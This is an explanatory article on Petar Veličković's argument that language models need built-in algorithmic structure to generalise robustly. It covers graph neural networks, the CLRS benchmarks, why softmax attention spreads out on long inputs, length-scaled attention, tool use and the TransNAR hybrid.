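# Petar Veličković on whether language models need built-in algorithmic structure to reason robustly

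## What does Veličković mean by robust reasoning, and how has his view developed?

Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, now do much that people would call reasoning. Petar Veličković, a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind and affiliated lecturer at the University of Cambridge, thinks they reason unreliably, partly because of their design. For example, a model that multiplies short numbers well may multiply long ones badly, and he doubts that more training data, a larger network or access to a calculator will fix that kind of failure. He expects that researchers will probably have to give these systems some of the structure of classical algorithms, the step-by-step procedures used for tasks such as sorting and path-finding. His speaker biography for CPHC's *UK Computing Summit 2025* (2025) describes his research as aligning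 neural networks to classical computation, to assess and improve how they behave "out of distribution", meaning on inputs that differ systematically from the training data.

### A procedure that may make mistakes

In *Monoids & Time*, the slides for his Copenhagen talk of 20 August 2024, Veličković (2024) defines reasoning as a robust procedure for solving instances of a problem, the definition his team at DeepMind uses. The procedure should behave consistently across all instances, but it need not be fully accurate, since human reasoning is often approximate too. It also need not be symbolic, and may run wholly or partly in "latent space", meaning in the vectors of numbers inside a network, with no written steps. A model that has really captured multiplication should therefore work equally well on every multiplication, but the slides include a table in which a Google model's accuracy drops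 as the numbers get longer. The test he returns to most is size generalisation, which means staying accurate on inputs larger than any in training.

"Equally well" cannot quite mean "equally often right". A clerk might know long multiplication but get one digit-product in a thousand wrong. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine digit-products, so the clerk would get about 99 per cent of such problems right. Multiplying two fifty-digit numbers takes 2,500, so the same procedure would give the right answer only about 8 per cent of the time. A falling score is therefore evidence that a model has no procedure only if it falls faster than the extra work explains.

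Veličković discusses this case in *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory*, an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released on 22 December 2025. The published transcript is machine-made and identifies speakers only by number. These remarks come from Speaker 3, who calls Andrew Dudzik a DeepMind colleague and graph learning a personal passion, which suggests that the speaker is Veličković. He says he would certainly make errors himself on fifty-digit numbers, and he is "fine with making mistakes". He wants a system that understands how much effort a computation needs, and that either estimates how likely it is to go wrong or says the problem is too large for it and declines. Classical algorithms often come with such information, such as proofs of correctness or bounds on the error, but he complains that language models learn to always attempt an answer.

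There is some evidence that the models Veličković had in mind judged their own reliability poorly. He and colleagues ran an experiment on Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, which is listed on *Petar Veličković*, his publication page at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. They measured each model's confidence in an answer with and without a reminder of its first choice. The reminder made models more confident and less willing to change their answer, yet they also gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Confidence that shifts for such reasons is a poor guide to when a calculation has failed. These models are now old, and the finding would need to be tested again before applying it to later ones.

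### Networks that match an algorithm step for step

The transformer is the network design behind current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a token gathers information from other tokens by softmax attention. The layer scores how relevant each of the other tokens is, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average.

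A graph neural network, or GNN, works on a graph, which is a set of nodes, some joined by edges. In each round, a message function computes a message from each of a node's neighbours, an aggregation function combines the messages, and an update function revises the node's vector. The aggregation must give the same result whatever order the messages come in, so designers choose a sum, a maximum or an average. Training adjusts only the message and update functions. A transformer is also a GNN if one treats tokens as nodes and joins each to the tokens it can attend to, and its aggregation is a weighted average.

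Such choices matter because many different functions fit the same training data. A model's inductive bias is whatever in its design or training makes it favour some of these functions over others. In the podcast, Veličković uses the transformer as an example. Once each token carries a label for its position, shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them. He says a plain network without that property would need exponentially more data to learn it. Transformers therefore already have built-in structure, and the dispute is over whether they have enough of the right kind.

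The Bellman-Ford algorithm illustrates the structure he would add. It finds the shortest distance from one node to all others. In a small example, three one-way roads run from A to B (length 4), A to C (length 1) and C to B (length 2). The distance from A starts at 0 for A itself and at infinity for B and C. In every round, each node is updated by adding the length of each road leading into it to the current distance of the node where that road starts, and keeping the smallest distance found so far.

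| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| After one round | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| After two rounds | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the first round B can use only the direct road, since C does not yet have a distance to pass on. In the second round C offers 1 + 2 = 3, which beats 4. Written out, with $d_u$ for the current distance of node $u$ and $w_{vu}$ for the length of the road from $v$ to $u$, a round is

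$$d_u \leftarrow \min\Big(d_u,\ \min_{v}\,(d_v + w_{vu})\Big).$$

A GNN has a component for each part of this. The node vectors hold the distances, the message function adds the edge, and the aggregation takes the minimum. A network built this way has to learn little more than addition. If the designer had chosen a sum instead of a minimum, B would receive 4 + 3 = 7 in the second round, and the trained parts would have to recover the 3 from that. Any method they found would depend on how many roads lead into a node, so it would be liable to fail on a bigger map.

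This matching of parts to steps is called algorithmic alignment. It is unrelated to aligning AI with human values, though Veličković (2023) played on the two senses in *The Melting Pot of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, calling it a quieter revolution that was happening while the world watched the alignment of language models. As Veličković recounts in *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, a group at MIT developed the theory and proved that the more closely a network's parts match an algorithm's steps, the fewer training examples it needs to reach a given error. The theorem concerns the amount of training data and does not by itself guarantee good performance on larger inputs. Veličković acknowledges that this loose alignment was not enough in practice, because GNNs also learned "clever hacks" that fitted the training graphs without following the procedure.

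He and his co-authors got further on path-finding problems with three additional choices. They reused one set of weights for as many rounds as the input required, whereas an ordinary stack of layers has a fixed depth. They aggregated with a maximum, which is equivalent to a minimum once the signs are flipped. And they trained the network on the algorithm's intermediate states as well as its final answer, so that after two rounds, for instance, it had to have found every shortest path of at most two roads. With these changes the networks handled inputs five times larger than those in training, which is a real gain but still far short of "all instances".

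### From a benchmark to a claim about language models

Veličković recalls in The Gradient that when this work began in 2019, he and his colleagues thought of it as little more than "a very neat benchmark". One reviewer wrote of a paper, "I am just not sure that this research should even exist". The work raised the question of why anyone would train a network to imitate an algorithm they could simply run.

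In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, which does not discuss language models, Veličković and Blundell (2021) argued that algorithms carry strong guarantees, but only for inputs in a tidy form that real-world data does not come in. To find the fastest route through a city with a textbook method, someone must first reduce each road's traffic to a single number. If the numbers are poor, the algorithm correctly solves the wrong problem. Having a network predict the numbers instead does not help much, since the rich data must still be reduced to one number per road. Veličković and Blundell called this the algorithmic bottleneck.

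Their blueprint removes it in two stages. First, an encoder $f$, a processor $P$ and a decoder $g$ learn together to imitate an algorithm $A$ on made-up abstract inputs $\bar{x}$, until $g(P(f(\bar{x}))) \approx A(\bar{x})$. Then the designer freezes the processor and trains a new encoder and decoder to connect it to raw data. The processor keeps the algorithm's steps but handles information as long vectors instead of single numbers. The method became known as neural algorithmic reasoning. They also described the alternative, networks that call existing algorithms as external tools, as a "very promising approach" that works well "when the existing known algorithms fit the problem at hand".

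The blueprint's most striking result came two years later. In The Gradient, Veličković describes a processor that he and two colleagues trained to compute maximum flows on small synthetic graphs, then applied to a graph 180,000 times larger, of the blood vessels in a mouse brain. It classified vessels better than earlier GNNs had. But a rough estimate of flow can help classify vessels even if the network can't compute flows correctly on a graph that large. The result is therefore stronger evidence that what the processor had learned was useful than that it was still executing the algorithm.

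By March 2023 Veličković's ambition had grown. His talk *Reasoning Algorithmically* (2023), given in Los Angeles on 2 March, was subtitled "from Toy Experiments to AGI Modules". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people across most tasks. In the abstract, which he used again in Cambridge on 28 April, he promises a personal account of how his understanding of the method and its potential "changed with time". The word "modules", meaning components, fits what his group had just built, a single GNN that learned thirty textbook algorithms at once and on average matched thirty separate specialist models on out-of-distribution inputs. In the essay he calls the reliability of algorithms "arguably" a missing step towards generally intelligent agents, but concedes that a library of fully algorithmic processors was still a long way off.

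In his Copenhagen slides of August 2024, Veličković applies the argument directly to language models. He writes, "Data & tools are not enough", and adds, "We (likely) need to change the model equations to capture computation better". The change he had in mind concerned timing. Most algorithms alter only a few variables at each step, whereas a transformer or a GNN recomputes every token or node in every layer, so it must learn to leave nearly all of them unchanged while making complicated updates to the rest. Veličković and three colleagues looked for networks whose results would not depend on when messages arrive. The minimum in Bellman-Ford has this property: a node that receives 4 and 3 ends up with 3 whether they arrive together or one after the other, in either order. A running average does not, because later arrivals count for more. Veličković reports in the slides that networks with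 more of this property executed algorithms better out of distribution. Those networks were GNNs, however, and the talk presented no language model with altered equations.

On 26 March 2025, in *LLMs as Graph Neural Networks*, Veličković (2025) told an audience of graph-learning researchers that language models are "by their design" vulnerable to failures of generalisation, and that people who study GNNs would find most of the causes familiar. One of those causes, on which he had co-written a proof, is that softmax attention becomes less sharp as the number of items grows.

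The podcast episode is the latest of these statements by release date and the easiest to misread. According to its description, the reason ChatGPT cannot reliably add large numbers "lies in the architecture". Speaker 1, apparently Dudzik, says that language models "cannot do addition". Veličković's own position is less categorical. He imagines a neural network that interprets the world and translates it into some abstract space, and a second component that carries out the computation "in a way that we can reason about". Designers might supply that component through priors (structure built into the network), through "very careful losses" (training objectives that push a network towards the right procedure), or by combining the system with tools, which he says has already proved very useful. He considers it "likely a bit too much to ask" for one model both to translate and to execute robustly.

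The dates do not support reading this as a retreat from "data & tools are not enough". The successes he cites in the episode, FunSearch, AlphaCode and AlphaGeometry, all became public between 2022 and January 2024, and the interview may well be older than its release, perhaps older than the Copenhagen slides. The two statements are also compatible, because tools can help without being enough if a model still has to give them the right inputs. Nor does a preference for structure have to mean a preference for new architectures. In a position paper on the Mila list, Veličković and his co-authors argue that the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training, is itself a source of inductive bias and that researchers should design it as one.

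The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and it comes from papers with several authors, which are weaker guides to what he personally thinks. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2026) work on the network's equations. They ran an evolutionary search over activation functions, the simple non-linear operations inside a network. They scored the candidates on data unlike the training data and found some that generalised better without losing accuracy on familiar inputs.

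In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) suggest an external sampler that remembers its state between calls as a "pragmatic solution" for systems that must make random choices often. They asked language models to make such choices, for example to pick one of four servers to inspect with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict which ones would go unguarded. If the choices were perfectly even, the attacker would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls, three recent Gemini models chose so unevenly that an attacker who had watched them would succeed at least 96 per cent of the time. The models correctly identified that the choice should be uniform but could not choose uniformly. Given a starting number and the code of a random-number generator, models could often work through the steps in writing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the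 true output 94 per cent of the time on whole numbers from 0 to 9. They struggled with a longer generator that required multiplying two large numbers.

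## Why might a transformer fail when its input grows?

### Long multiplication, then and now

In his August 2024 Copenhagen slides, Veličković showed how often Gemini Ultra, the largest of Google's first Gemini models, multiplied correctly when prompted only with "What is a * b?".

| Digits in each number | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra's accuracy | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
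| Accuracy at a constant error rate | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The bottom row shows the accuracy we would expect if the model, like the clerk, got a fixed share of digit-products wrong, with that share set to match its two-digit score. Gemini Ultra's accuracy fell far faster than that, so it was not applying the same procedure at every length.

Leading models can now largely overcome this problem if they can write out their working. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested models on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 14.2 per cent of products exactly right. With maximal reasoning it got 97.8 per cent, writing about 8,700 tokens per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 20.6 to 42.2 per cent. The researchers told the models not to use tools, but could not check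 that the proprietary ones complied.

The best models of late 2026 do better still. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon 20 multiplication problems at each of six lengths, from 2 to 20 digits, and lists no tools among the settings. All three models got every product right. The only mistakes were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Claude missed one sum in 20 at 300 digits and three in 20 at 1,000, which is about what a constant chance of error per digit would produce. Gemini missed 11 of the 1,000-digit sums, eight of them because it ran out of its 32,768 tokens. As far as 20 problems per length can show, these models multiply numbers of up to 20 digits consistently enough to meet Veličković's definition.

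Small models still struggle with arithmetic when they have to answer at once. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5 per cent of three-digit products right and Gemma 4 E2B only 2.6 per cent. Larger models from 2025 also lost accuracy on long sums when Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked them for "just the answer" in *AI-rithmetic*. Some of the errors were in carrying, which the models got wrong with a roughly constant probability in columns that summed to 9 or 10. Other errors seem to come from how a model splits up text. GPT-5, which reads digits in groups of three, added more accurately when the numbers' length was a multiple of three.

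### Thirty textbook algorithms

To test more than multiplication, Veličković wants problems whose correct answers a program can generate reliably, efficiently and for any distribution of inputs. He concludes that the tests should use polynomial-time algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A tester can then train a model on lists of up to 16 numbers, test it on new lists of 64, and know the right answer to each. This wouldn't work for a task such as finding the shortest tour of many cities, because no known method solves every large instance efficiently. However, the tests cover only the execution of known procedures on tidy inputs, which is just part of what people mean by reasoning.

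Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) built such a test for GNNs in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*. CLRS stands for Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. The team listed 94 algorithms and data structures from the book and kept 30 algorithms, which cover sorting, searching, dynamic programming, graphs, strings and geometry. They dropped tasks with numerical answers because the score would depend on how a network represents numbers. The benchmark therefore omits multiplication, and in its shortest-path tasks the network has to identify the edges on the path, not compute its length. The benchmark, CLRS-30, generates problems of any input size, along with the correct outputs and "hints", which are the algorithm's intermediate states. The single GNN that learned thirty algorithms at once was trained on CLRS-30.

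*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (Markeeva, McLeish and colleagues, 2024), which Veličković co-wrote, turned the same problems into text. In insertion sort, for example, the model receives the list 5 2 4 3 1, writes the list after each insertion, and then writes the sorted result. Only the final answer is scored, and it must match the correct one exactly.

The team trained two versions of Gemma 2B, a small open Google model, on all thirty tasks together, with tools switched off. One version was standard, and the other used randomised position labels, which earlier work had found to help with longer inputs. Training sizes started at 4 and reached 31 for insertion sort and Bellman-Ford, but only 10 for bubble sort and 5 for finding bridges in a graph. The team then tested every size up to 64 that fitted in the model's context.

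Randomised positions helped, but the benefit shrank quickly beyond the largest training size. The team wrote that language models "barely extrapolate at all", whereas graph networks on CLRS-30 easily handled inputs four times larger than those in training. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which got two worked examples and no special training, did worse than the trained Gemma models.

The comparison with graph networks is somewhat unfair to the language model. Graph networks receive the problem as a graph and can update every part of the answer at once, while a language model writes one token at a time. The team suspects this difference causes the gap. The text version also omits much of the working. To save space, it prints only one variable, so the Bellman-Ford trace records each node's predecessor on the path but not the distances. A person would also struggle to run Bellman-Ford on a large graph without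 writing down any distances. Some of the failure may therefore come from the format of the traces rather than from the transformer.

### Why attention spreads out

Veličković identifies softmax attention as one cause. Many algorithms need what he calls sharp decisions, in which the result depends on a fixed number of items however many there are. For example, the maximum of a list equals one item, however long the list is. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove that softmax attention cannot stay sharp as the number of items grows.

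Softmax gives item $i$, with score $z_i$, the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\theta}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\theta}},$$

where $\theta$ is the temperature, normally 1. No item ever gets a weight of exactly zero, so every extra item takes a little weight from the others. Suppose that no two scores differ by more than $d$. One item gets the most weight when it has the highest possible score and the other $n-1$ items all have the lowest, so at temperature 1

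$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + n - 1}.$$

For $d = 5$, the top item can have a weight of at most about 0.91 among 16 items, 0.13 among 1,024 and 0.009 among 16,384. In the last case the other items supply more than 99 per cent of the average, even when the attention head (one of the units in a layer that compute these weights) gives the top item the largest possible lead in score. The paper's proof uses the slightly looser limit $e^{d/\theta}/n$, which also shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

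It remains to show that $d$ has a ceiling in a real transformer. The argument runs as follows.

1. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the network lie in a bounded region.
2. Feedforward layers, which process each token separately, are continuous functions, and these map a bounded region of this kind to another one.
3. An attention layer outputs weighted averages, and an average cannot lie outside the region spanned by the things averaged, however many there are.
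4. The scores are products of vectors from these regions, so in a trained network they have fixed upper and lower limits that do not depend on $n$.

The theorem applies to heads that attend to the whole input, in a network with continuous feedforward layers, softmax attention, a finite vocabulary and a temperature above zero. For any threshold, however small, every attention weight falls below it once the input is long enough.

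To isolate the effect, the team trained a network with a single attention head on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The network had to predict the class of the item with the highest priority. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
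| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

The bottom row shows the team's remedy, which is to lower the temperature and so stretch the differences between scores. In the example with $d = 5$, a temperature of about 0.54 makes a gap of 5 act like one of 9.2, which restores the weight of 0.91 at 1,024 items. Adaptive temperature measures how spread out a head's weights are and lowers the temperature according to a curve fitted in advance. Setting the temperature to zero would put all the weight on the top-scoring item, but on large inputs that is often the wrong item.

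The gains in the table are real but small, probably because of the task's design. Priorities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the average gap between the best item and the runner-up is about 1/17 among 16 items and 1/16,385 among 16,384. As the input grows, the network must therefore distinguish closer values as well as keep its attention from spreading, and lowering the temperature cannot correct a wrong ranking. The fall to 12.4 per cent therefore overstates the damage from dispersion alone.

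The method worked better in a full language model. Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on CLRS-Text with adaptive temperature in every head, and it beat the ordinary version on nearly all thirty algorithms. The exceptions included heapsort, bubble sort and Kruskal's algorithm, perhaps because their long traces exceeded the lengths used to fit the curve. But the researchers call the method "ad-hoc" and stress that the theorem still applies. They would rather see research on architectures that do not rely entirely on softmax.

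### From spread-out attention to wrong answers

The theorem is sound, but it does not explain the Gemini Ultra table. A prompt with two three-digit numbers is only about a dozen tokens long, and at that length a head with $d = 5$ can still put more than 90 per cent of its weight on one token, so the errors must have another cause. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) suggests one. A middle digit of a product depends on many pairs of digits and on the carry from the columns before. A model with standard fine-tuning did not learn these long-range links, but a model whose training began with written steps and gradually removed them did. For short numbers, the obstacle therefore seems to lie more in the training than in what attention can express. This fits Veličković's interest in better training objectives but does not support adding new layers.

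The theorem also doesn't specify how long an input must be before attention starts to lose focus. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores in two Gemma models as they read a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the spread averaged 5.7 and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 across heads. By the formula above, one item can hold half the weight until it has about $e^d$ competitors, which is roughly 300 for a head with the average spread and 2.6 million for the head with the widest. In Gemma 7B, the widest spread was 32.7, which raises the figure above 100 trillion. These are best cases, since real competitors do not all have the lowest possible score, but they show that some heads could stay sharp on any input a user is likely to supply.

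A blurred head does not always produce a wrong answer, but the paper gives a case in which it must. If one item of type A sits among enough items of type B, its weight becomes too small for the computer's number format to represent. A network with one attention head then cannot tell this input from one made only of B, so it gets one of the two wrong. The team sketches a similar argument for deep transformers, but admits that depth complicates the question of when the failure occurs. Residual connections, which carry each token's vector past the attention layer unchanged, preserve information that a blurred head would lose, and later layers can widen the spread of scores again.

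All this applies to a single pass through the network. A model that writes intermediate steps can split a large decision into many small ones, and the theorem does not show that such a model must fail. The theorem is still relevant, though, because each new step adds tokens, and a head that attends to all of them still has to find the few that matter. Mohsenvand proved a related limit on testing and checked the proof by computer. When each step takes the earlier ones as input, no finite set of tests can guarantee that a model is right at every length. For any such set, he constructs a model with one attention head that passes every test but fails on some longer run. A perfect score up to 20 digits therefore cannot rule out such a fault, though the proof does not show that trained models have one.

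### Scores that grow with the input

The worked example suggests a way around the theorem. To keep the top weight at 0.91, the gap between scores must grow with the logarithm of the number of items, from 5 at 16 items to 9.2 at 1,024 and 12.0 at 16,384. A designer can achieve this by multiplying the scores by $\log n$. The scores then have no fixed limit, so the theorem no longer applies.

The idea dates from at least 2022, when David Chiang and Peter Cholak proposed it, and several groups have since developed it. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies scores by $s \log n$, where each head learns its own $s$. If one item leads all the others by a margin $g$, its weight becomes

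$$\frac{n^{sg}}{n^{sg} + n - 1}.$$

Attention sharpens as the input grows only if $sg$ exceeds 1. With $s = 0.43$, a value Nakanishi uses as an illustration, a lead of 3 gives a weight of 0.88 among 1,024 items and 0.94 among 16,384. A lead of 2 gives weights of 0.27 and 0.20, so attention still spreads out, but more slowly. The model therefore still has to learn to separate the right item from the rest by a large enough margin.

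In practice the method helps a good deal. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compares versions of it on a test in which a model must find a fact planted in a long text. Without scaling, the model did poorly on texts longer than those in training. Multiplying all scores by a constant 1.5 helped, and a factor that grew with the logarithm of the position helped most. A related scheme in *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) extended a model to contexts at least 16 times longer without further training. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, also adopts temperature scaling and cites a theoretical result that the scaling factor must grow in proportion to $\log n$ to keep attention sharp. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko et al., 2025) combines learned scaling with a replacement for softmax that can give irrelevant items a weight of exactly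 zero.

Input length can still affect a transformer when its attention weights are sharper. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) repeats the maximum-finding task, again training on up to 16 items and testing on up to 16,384. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, reduced how much attention spread out. But the variance of the attention outputs still shrank as inputs grew, so later layers received values unlike those they had trained on. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) proposes another use of normalisation, after the attention step, as a general aid.

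Length scaling is an inductive bias because it builds in the assumption that a lookup should work the same way among ten items or ten thousand. It is algorithmic only in a narrow sense, because it brings attention closer to taking a maximum, the aggregation that helped Veličković's graph networks find shortest paths, but doesn't supply a whole procedure. Length scaling supports his view that the equations need to change, but it suggests that a small change can fix this fault without altering the rest of the transformer.

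*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) uses a network with much more structure than a transformer. It is a neural cellular automaton, in which every cell in a row or grid repeatedly applies the same learned rule to its neighbours. With 321 parameters and training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error in the tests. No cell has to search a longer input, and the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers, to 4,106 for the longest. Multiplying a transformer's attention scores by $\log n$ doesn't add these extra steps.

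## Would tools or a hybrid architecture fix the problem?

The simplest remedy for a model that fails to multiply long numbers reliably is to let it call a calculator, which handles them as reliably as short ones. Veličković accepts that tools help. He says on Machine Learning Street Talk that most of the big scientific advances he knows of involving language models paired the model with an algorithm that made it robust. His examples are three Google DeepMind systems. In FunSearch, a language model writes short programs, and a genetic algorithm keeps the best-scoring ones and returns them to the model to vary. AlphaCode generates many solutions to a programming-contest problem, then groups those that behave alike to decide which to submit. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests extra points and lines for a diagram, and a theorem prover works out what follows from them.

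He says the algorithms in these systems have "very nice correctness guarantees". That is true of the theorem prover, but neither a genetic algorithm nor clustering guarantees a correct answer. FunSearch is reliable because it runs every program and scores the result. With automatic checking of this kind, a model can be wrong most of the time without doing much harm.

A calculator correctly multiplies whatever numbers it receives, but it doesn't check whether they are the right ones. Veličković therefore objects that even the best tool "is not going to save you if you cannot predict the right inputs".

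A model can copy the inputs incorrectly or choose the wrong ones. Copying should now be a small problem for leading models. The late-2026 models that Mohsenvand tested got every product right when multiplying two 20-digit numbers in writing, which requires reading all 40 digits correctly. Choosing inputs is harder because of the algorithmic bottleneck that Veličković and Blundell described. For example, if a model misjudges the delay on a bridge, a route planner still returns a plausible route.

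The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 partly answer the objection, since they can read what a tool returns and try again. A crash gives the agent an error message to work from, but a valid call with a wrong number in it does not. Uncaught errors add up. If an agent gets the inputs right 99.9 per cent of the time, a task that needs 1,000 correct calls succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The objection therefore weakens as models improve and make fewer of these errors.

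In the same episode, Andrew Dudzik argues that tool calls can also be inefficient. A long problem may need many small sums and counts, and stopping to call a tool for each one is slow. A tool may also return an unexpected result, so the model has to go back and rethink. He expects "big efficiency gains" from a model that can do basic computation internally. An agent can avoid much of the delay by writing one program that does all the sums in a single call. That doesn't work when the model has to interpret something between sums, such as which items in a contract count towards a total.

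### A graph network inside a language model

Veličković's alternative is to put the algorithmic component inside the model, where the parts can exchange vectors instead of text. He and seven colleagues built a hybrid of this kind, called TransNAR. *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes it as giving the transformer an "internal tool".

1. The researchers supply each problem twice, as text for a transformer and as a graph for a GNN. For a sorting problem, the graph has one node for each number in the list.
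2. The GNN has already learned to execute the thirty CLRS-30 algorithms. It runs for a series of rounds and produces a vector for every node and every edge.
3. The transformer processes the text. Between its usual layers are cross-attention layers, in which each token gathers information from the GNN's vectors.
4. A gate controls how much of that information reaches the token. If the transformer has already learned from ordinary text, the gate starts closed, so that the new input doesn't disrupt that learning.
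5. The transformer writes the answer. Training adjusts the transformer and the cross-attention layers but leaves the GNN frozen, because further training would destroy its robustness.

Cross-attention works like softmax attention, except that a token scores nodes instead of other tokens. Token $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, and each node $u$ has a key vector $k_u$ and a value vector $v_u$. The node's score is $q_i\cdot k_u/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the token receives the weighted average of the value vectors. The transformer does the same for the edges and merges the two results.

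The team trained a small transformer, with six layers and 70 million parameters, on CLRS-Text, using four random seeds for each version. The paper gives the training sizes as "[4, 8] and 12", which probably means every size from 4 to 8, plus 12. Those six sizes and the other two test sizes, 10 and 14, make eight. With 10,000 examples per size for each of thirty algorithms, the total is 2.4 million, which matches the paper's figure.

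The team tested sizes 10, 12 and 14. It scored each answer by the share of elements that were correct, and gave zero if the answer had the wrong shape, such as 12 numbers instead of 14. This is more lenient than the exact match the CLRS-Text team required.

TransNAR beat the same transformer without a GNN on most algorithms. On input sizes outside the training data, it gained more than 20 percentage points in several of the eight algorithm families. Part of the gain came from producing answers of the right shape, which the plain transformer often failed to do at new sizes. This is a real improvement, but the transformer may have needed little of the GNN's computation to achieve it, because the graph itself shows how many items there are.

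The hybrid did not beat the plain transformer on binary search, maximum subarray, finding the minimum or quickselect. All four involve finding a position in a list, and Bounsi and colleagues suspect that the model could not handle positions that were absent from its training data. They also suggest that the cross-attention layers may have decoded the GNN's final vectors poorly. The second explanation is plausible for finding the minimum, because that task should be easy for a GNN that aggregates with a maximum.

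Another result also points to the connection between the two parts. In early versions, the hybrid scored near zero wherever the plain transformer did. It did reasonably well on some of those tasks only after the team randomised the position labels. One of them was Prim's algorithm, which connects all the points in a network using links with the lowest total weight. An internal tool therefore has a version of the problem Veličković sees in external ones, since a correct result doesn't help if the model can't read it.

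### What the comparison measured

The transformer had not trained on problems of size 14, but the GNN had trained on problems of up to 16 items, so the tests stayed within the GNN's training range. They show that a transformer can use a GNN to handle sizes missing from its own training data, but not that the whole system can handle sizes new to both parts. The increase from 12 to 14 was also small, partly because larger problems would not fit in the transformer's 2,048-token context. Cross-attention might become a weak point on much larger graphs because it uses softmax. Each token attends over 196 edge vectors in a graph of 14 nodes, and over a million in a graph of 1,000 nodes.

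TransNAR's need for a ready-made graph is a more serious limitation. Veličković objects that a model using tools has to supply the right inputs, but in the TransNAR experiment the researchers supplied them. Given the same graph, an ordinary program for each algorithm would have been right at every input size, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an internal GNN to an external program. A better test would give each system an untidy description and make it work out the graph. Bounsi and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and hope others will try more ambiguous problems.

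The plain transformer also had few of the aids language models now get. The team ruled out tools because it wanted to measure the model's own reasoning. It ruled out special prompts because it thinks robust reasoning should not depend on how someone words a clear question. In the paper's examples, the text goes from the problem to the answer with no intermediate steps. The GNN could work through the problem over many rounds, so some of TransNAR's advantage may come from extra computation rather than algorithmic structure.

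The experiment also did not test language understanding, which the paper presents as the transformer's contribution. The problems follow a fixed template, and the findings were the same when the transformer started with random weights, with no earlier training on ordinary text.

Bounsi and colleagues propose removing the need for a graph through distillation, which means training an ordinary transformer to reproduce what TransNAR has learned. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) uses a related method to distil algorithms into a pre-trained language model from programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The researchers tried it with three algorithms and found that it can improve out-of-distribution performance. This suggests that an ordinary transformer can learn an algorithm without a permanent extra component. But someone had to write each of those algorithms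 by hand, whereas a transformer distilled from TransNAR would acquire thirty that a GNN had learned.

Another group has applied the TransNAR design to a more practical problem, guiding several robots across a grid without collisions (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners informed Large Language Model for Multi-Agent Path Finding*). They first train a GNN to imitate Conflict-Based Search, a classical algorithm that finds the best routes but is slow. They then freeze the GNN and a language model, and train only the cross-attention between them for a few thousand steps. They report that the hybrid clearly outperforms earlier methods based on language models. However, the GNN had already learned to predict each robot's next move, so the hybrid must also outperform the GNN alone to show that the language model adds anything.

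### From symmetries to monoids

Veličković's other route is to change the network's equations. He came to it from geometric deep learning, which builds networks around symmetries, such as the fact that shifting a photograph of a cat should not change the label "cat". Mathematicians describe symmetries using groups, which are collections of transformations where any two combine to make another and each has an inverse that undoes it.

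Algorithms often can't be undone. In the earlier three-road example, the direct road from A to B had length 4, and the shortest distances from A were 0, 3 and 1. These distances would be the same if the direct road had length 10, so nobody could recover the map from them. Veličković therefore looked for mathematics that does not require inverses.

A monoid is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, where grouping doesn't matter and one neutral element leaves every element unchanged. Taking the minimum of two numbers is one such rule. It combines 4 and 3 into 3, its neutral element is infinity, and the 4 can't be recovered from the result. A category is even more general. It consists of objects and arrows between them, and two arrows combine only if one ends where the other begins. Likewise, one computer program can use another's output only if it is the right type of data.

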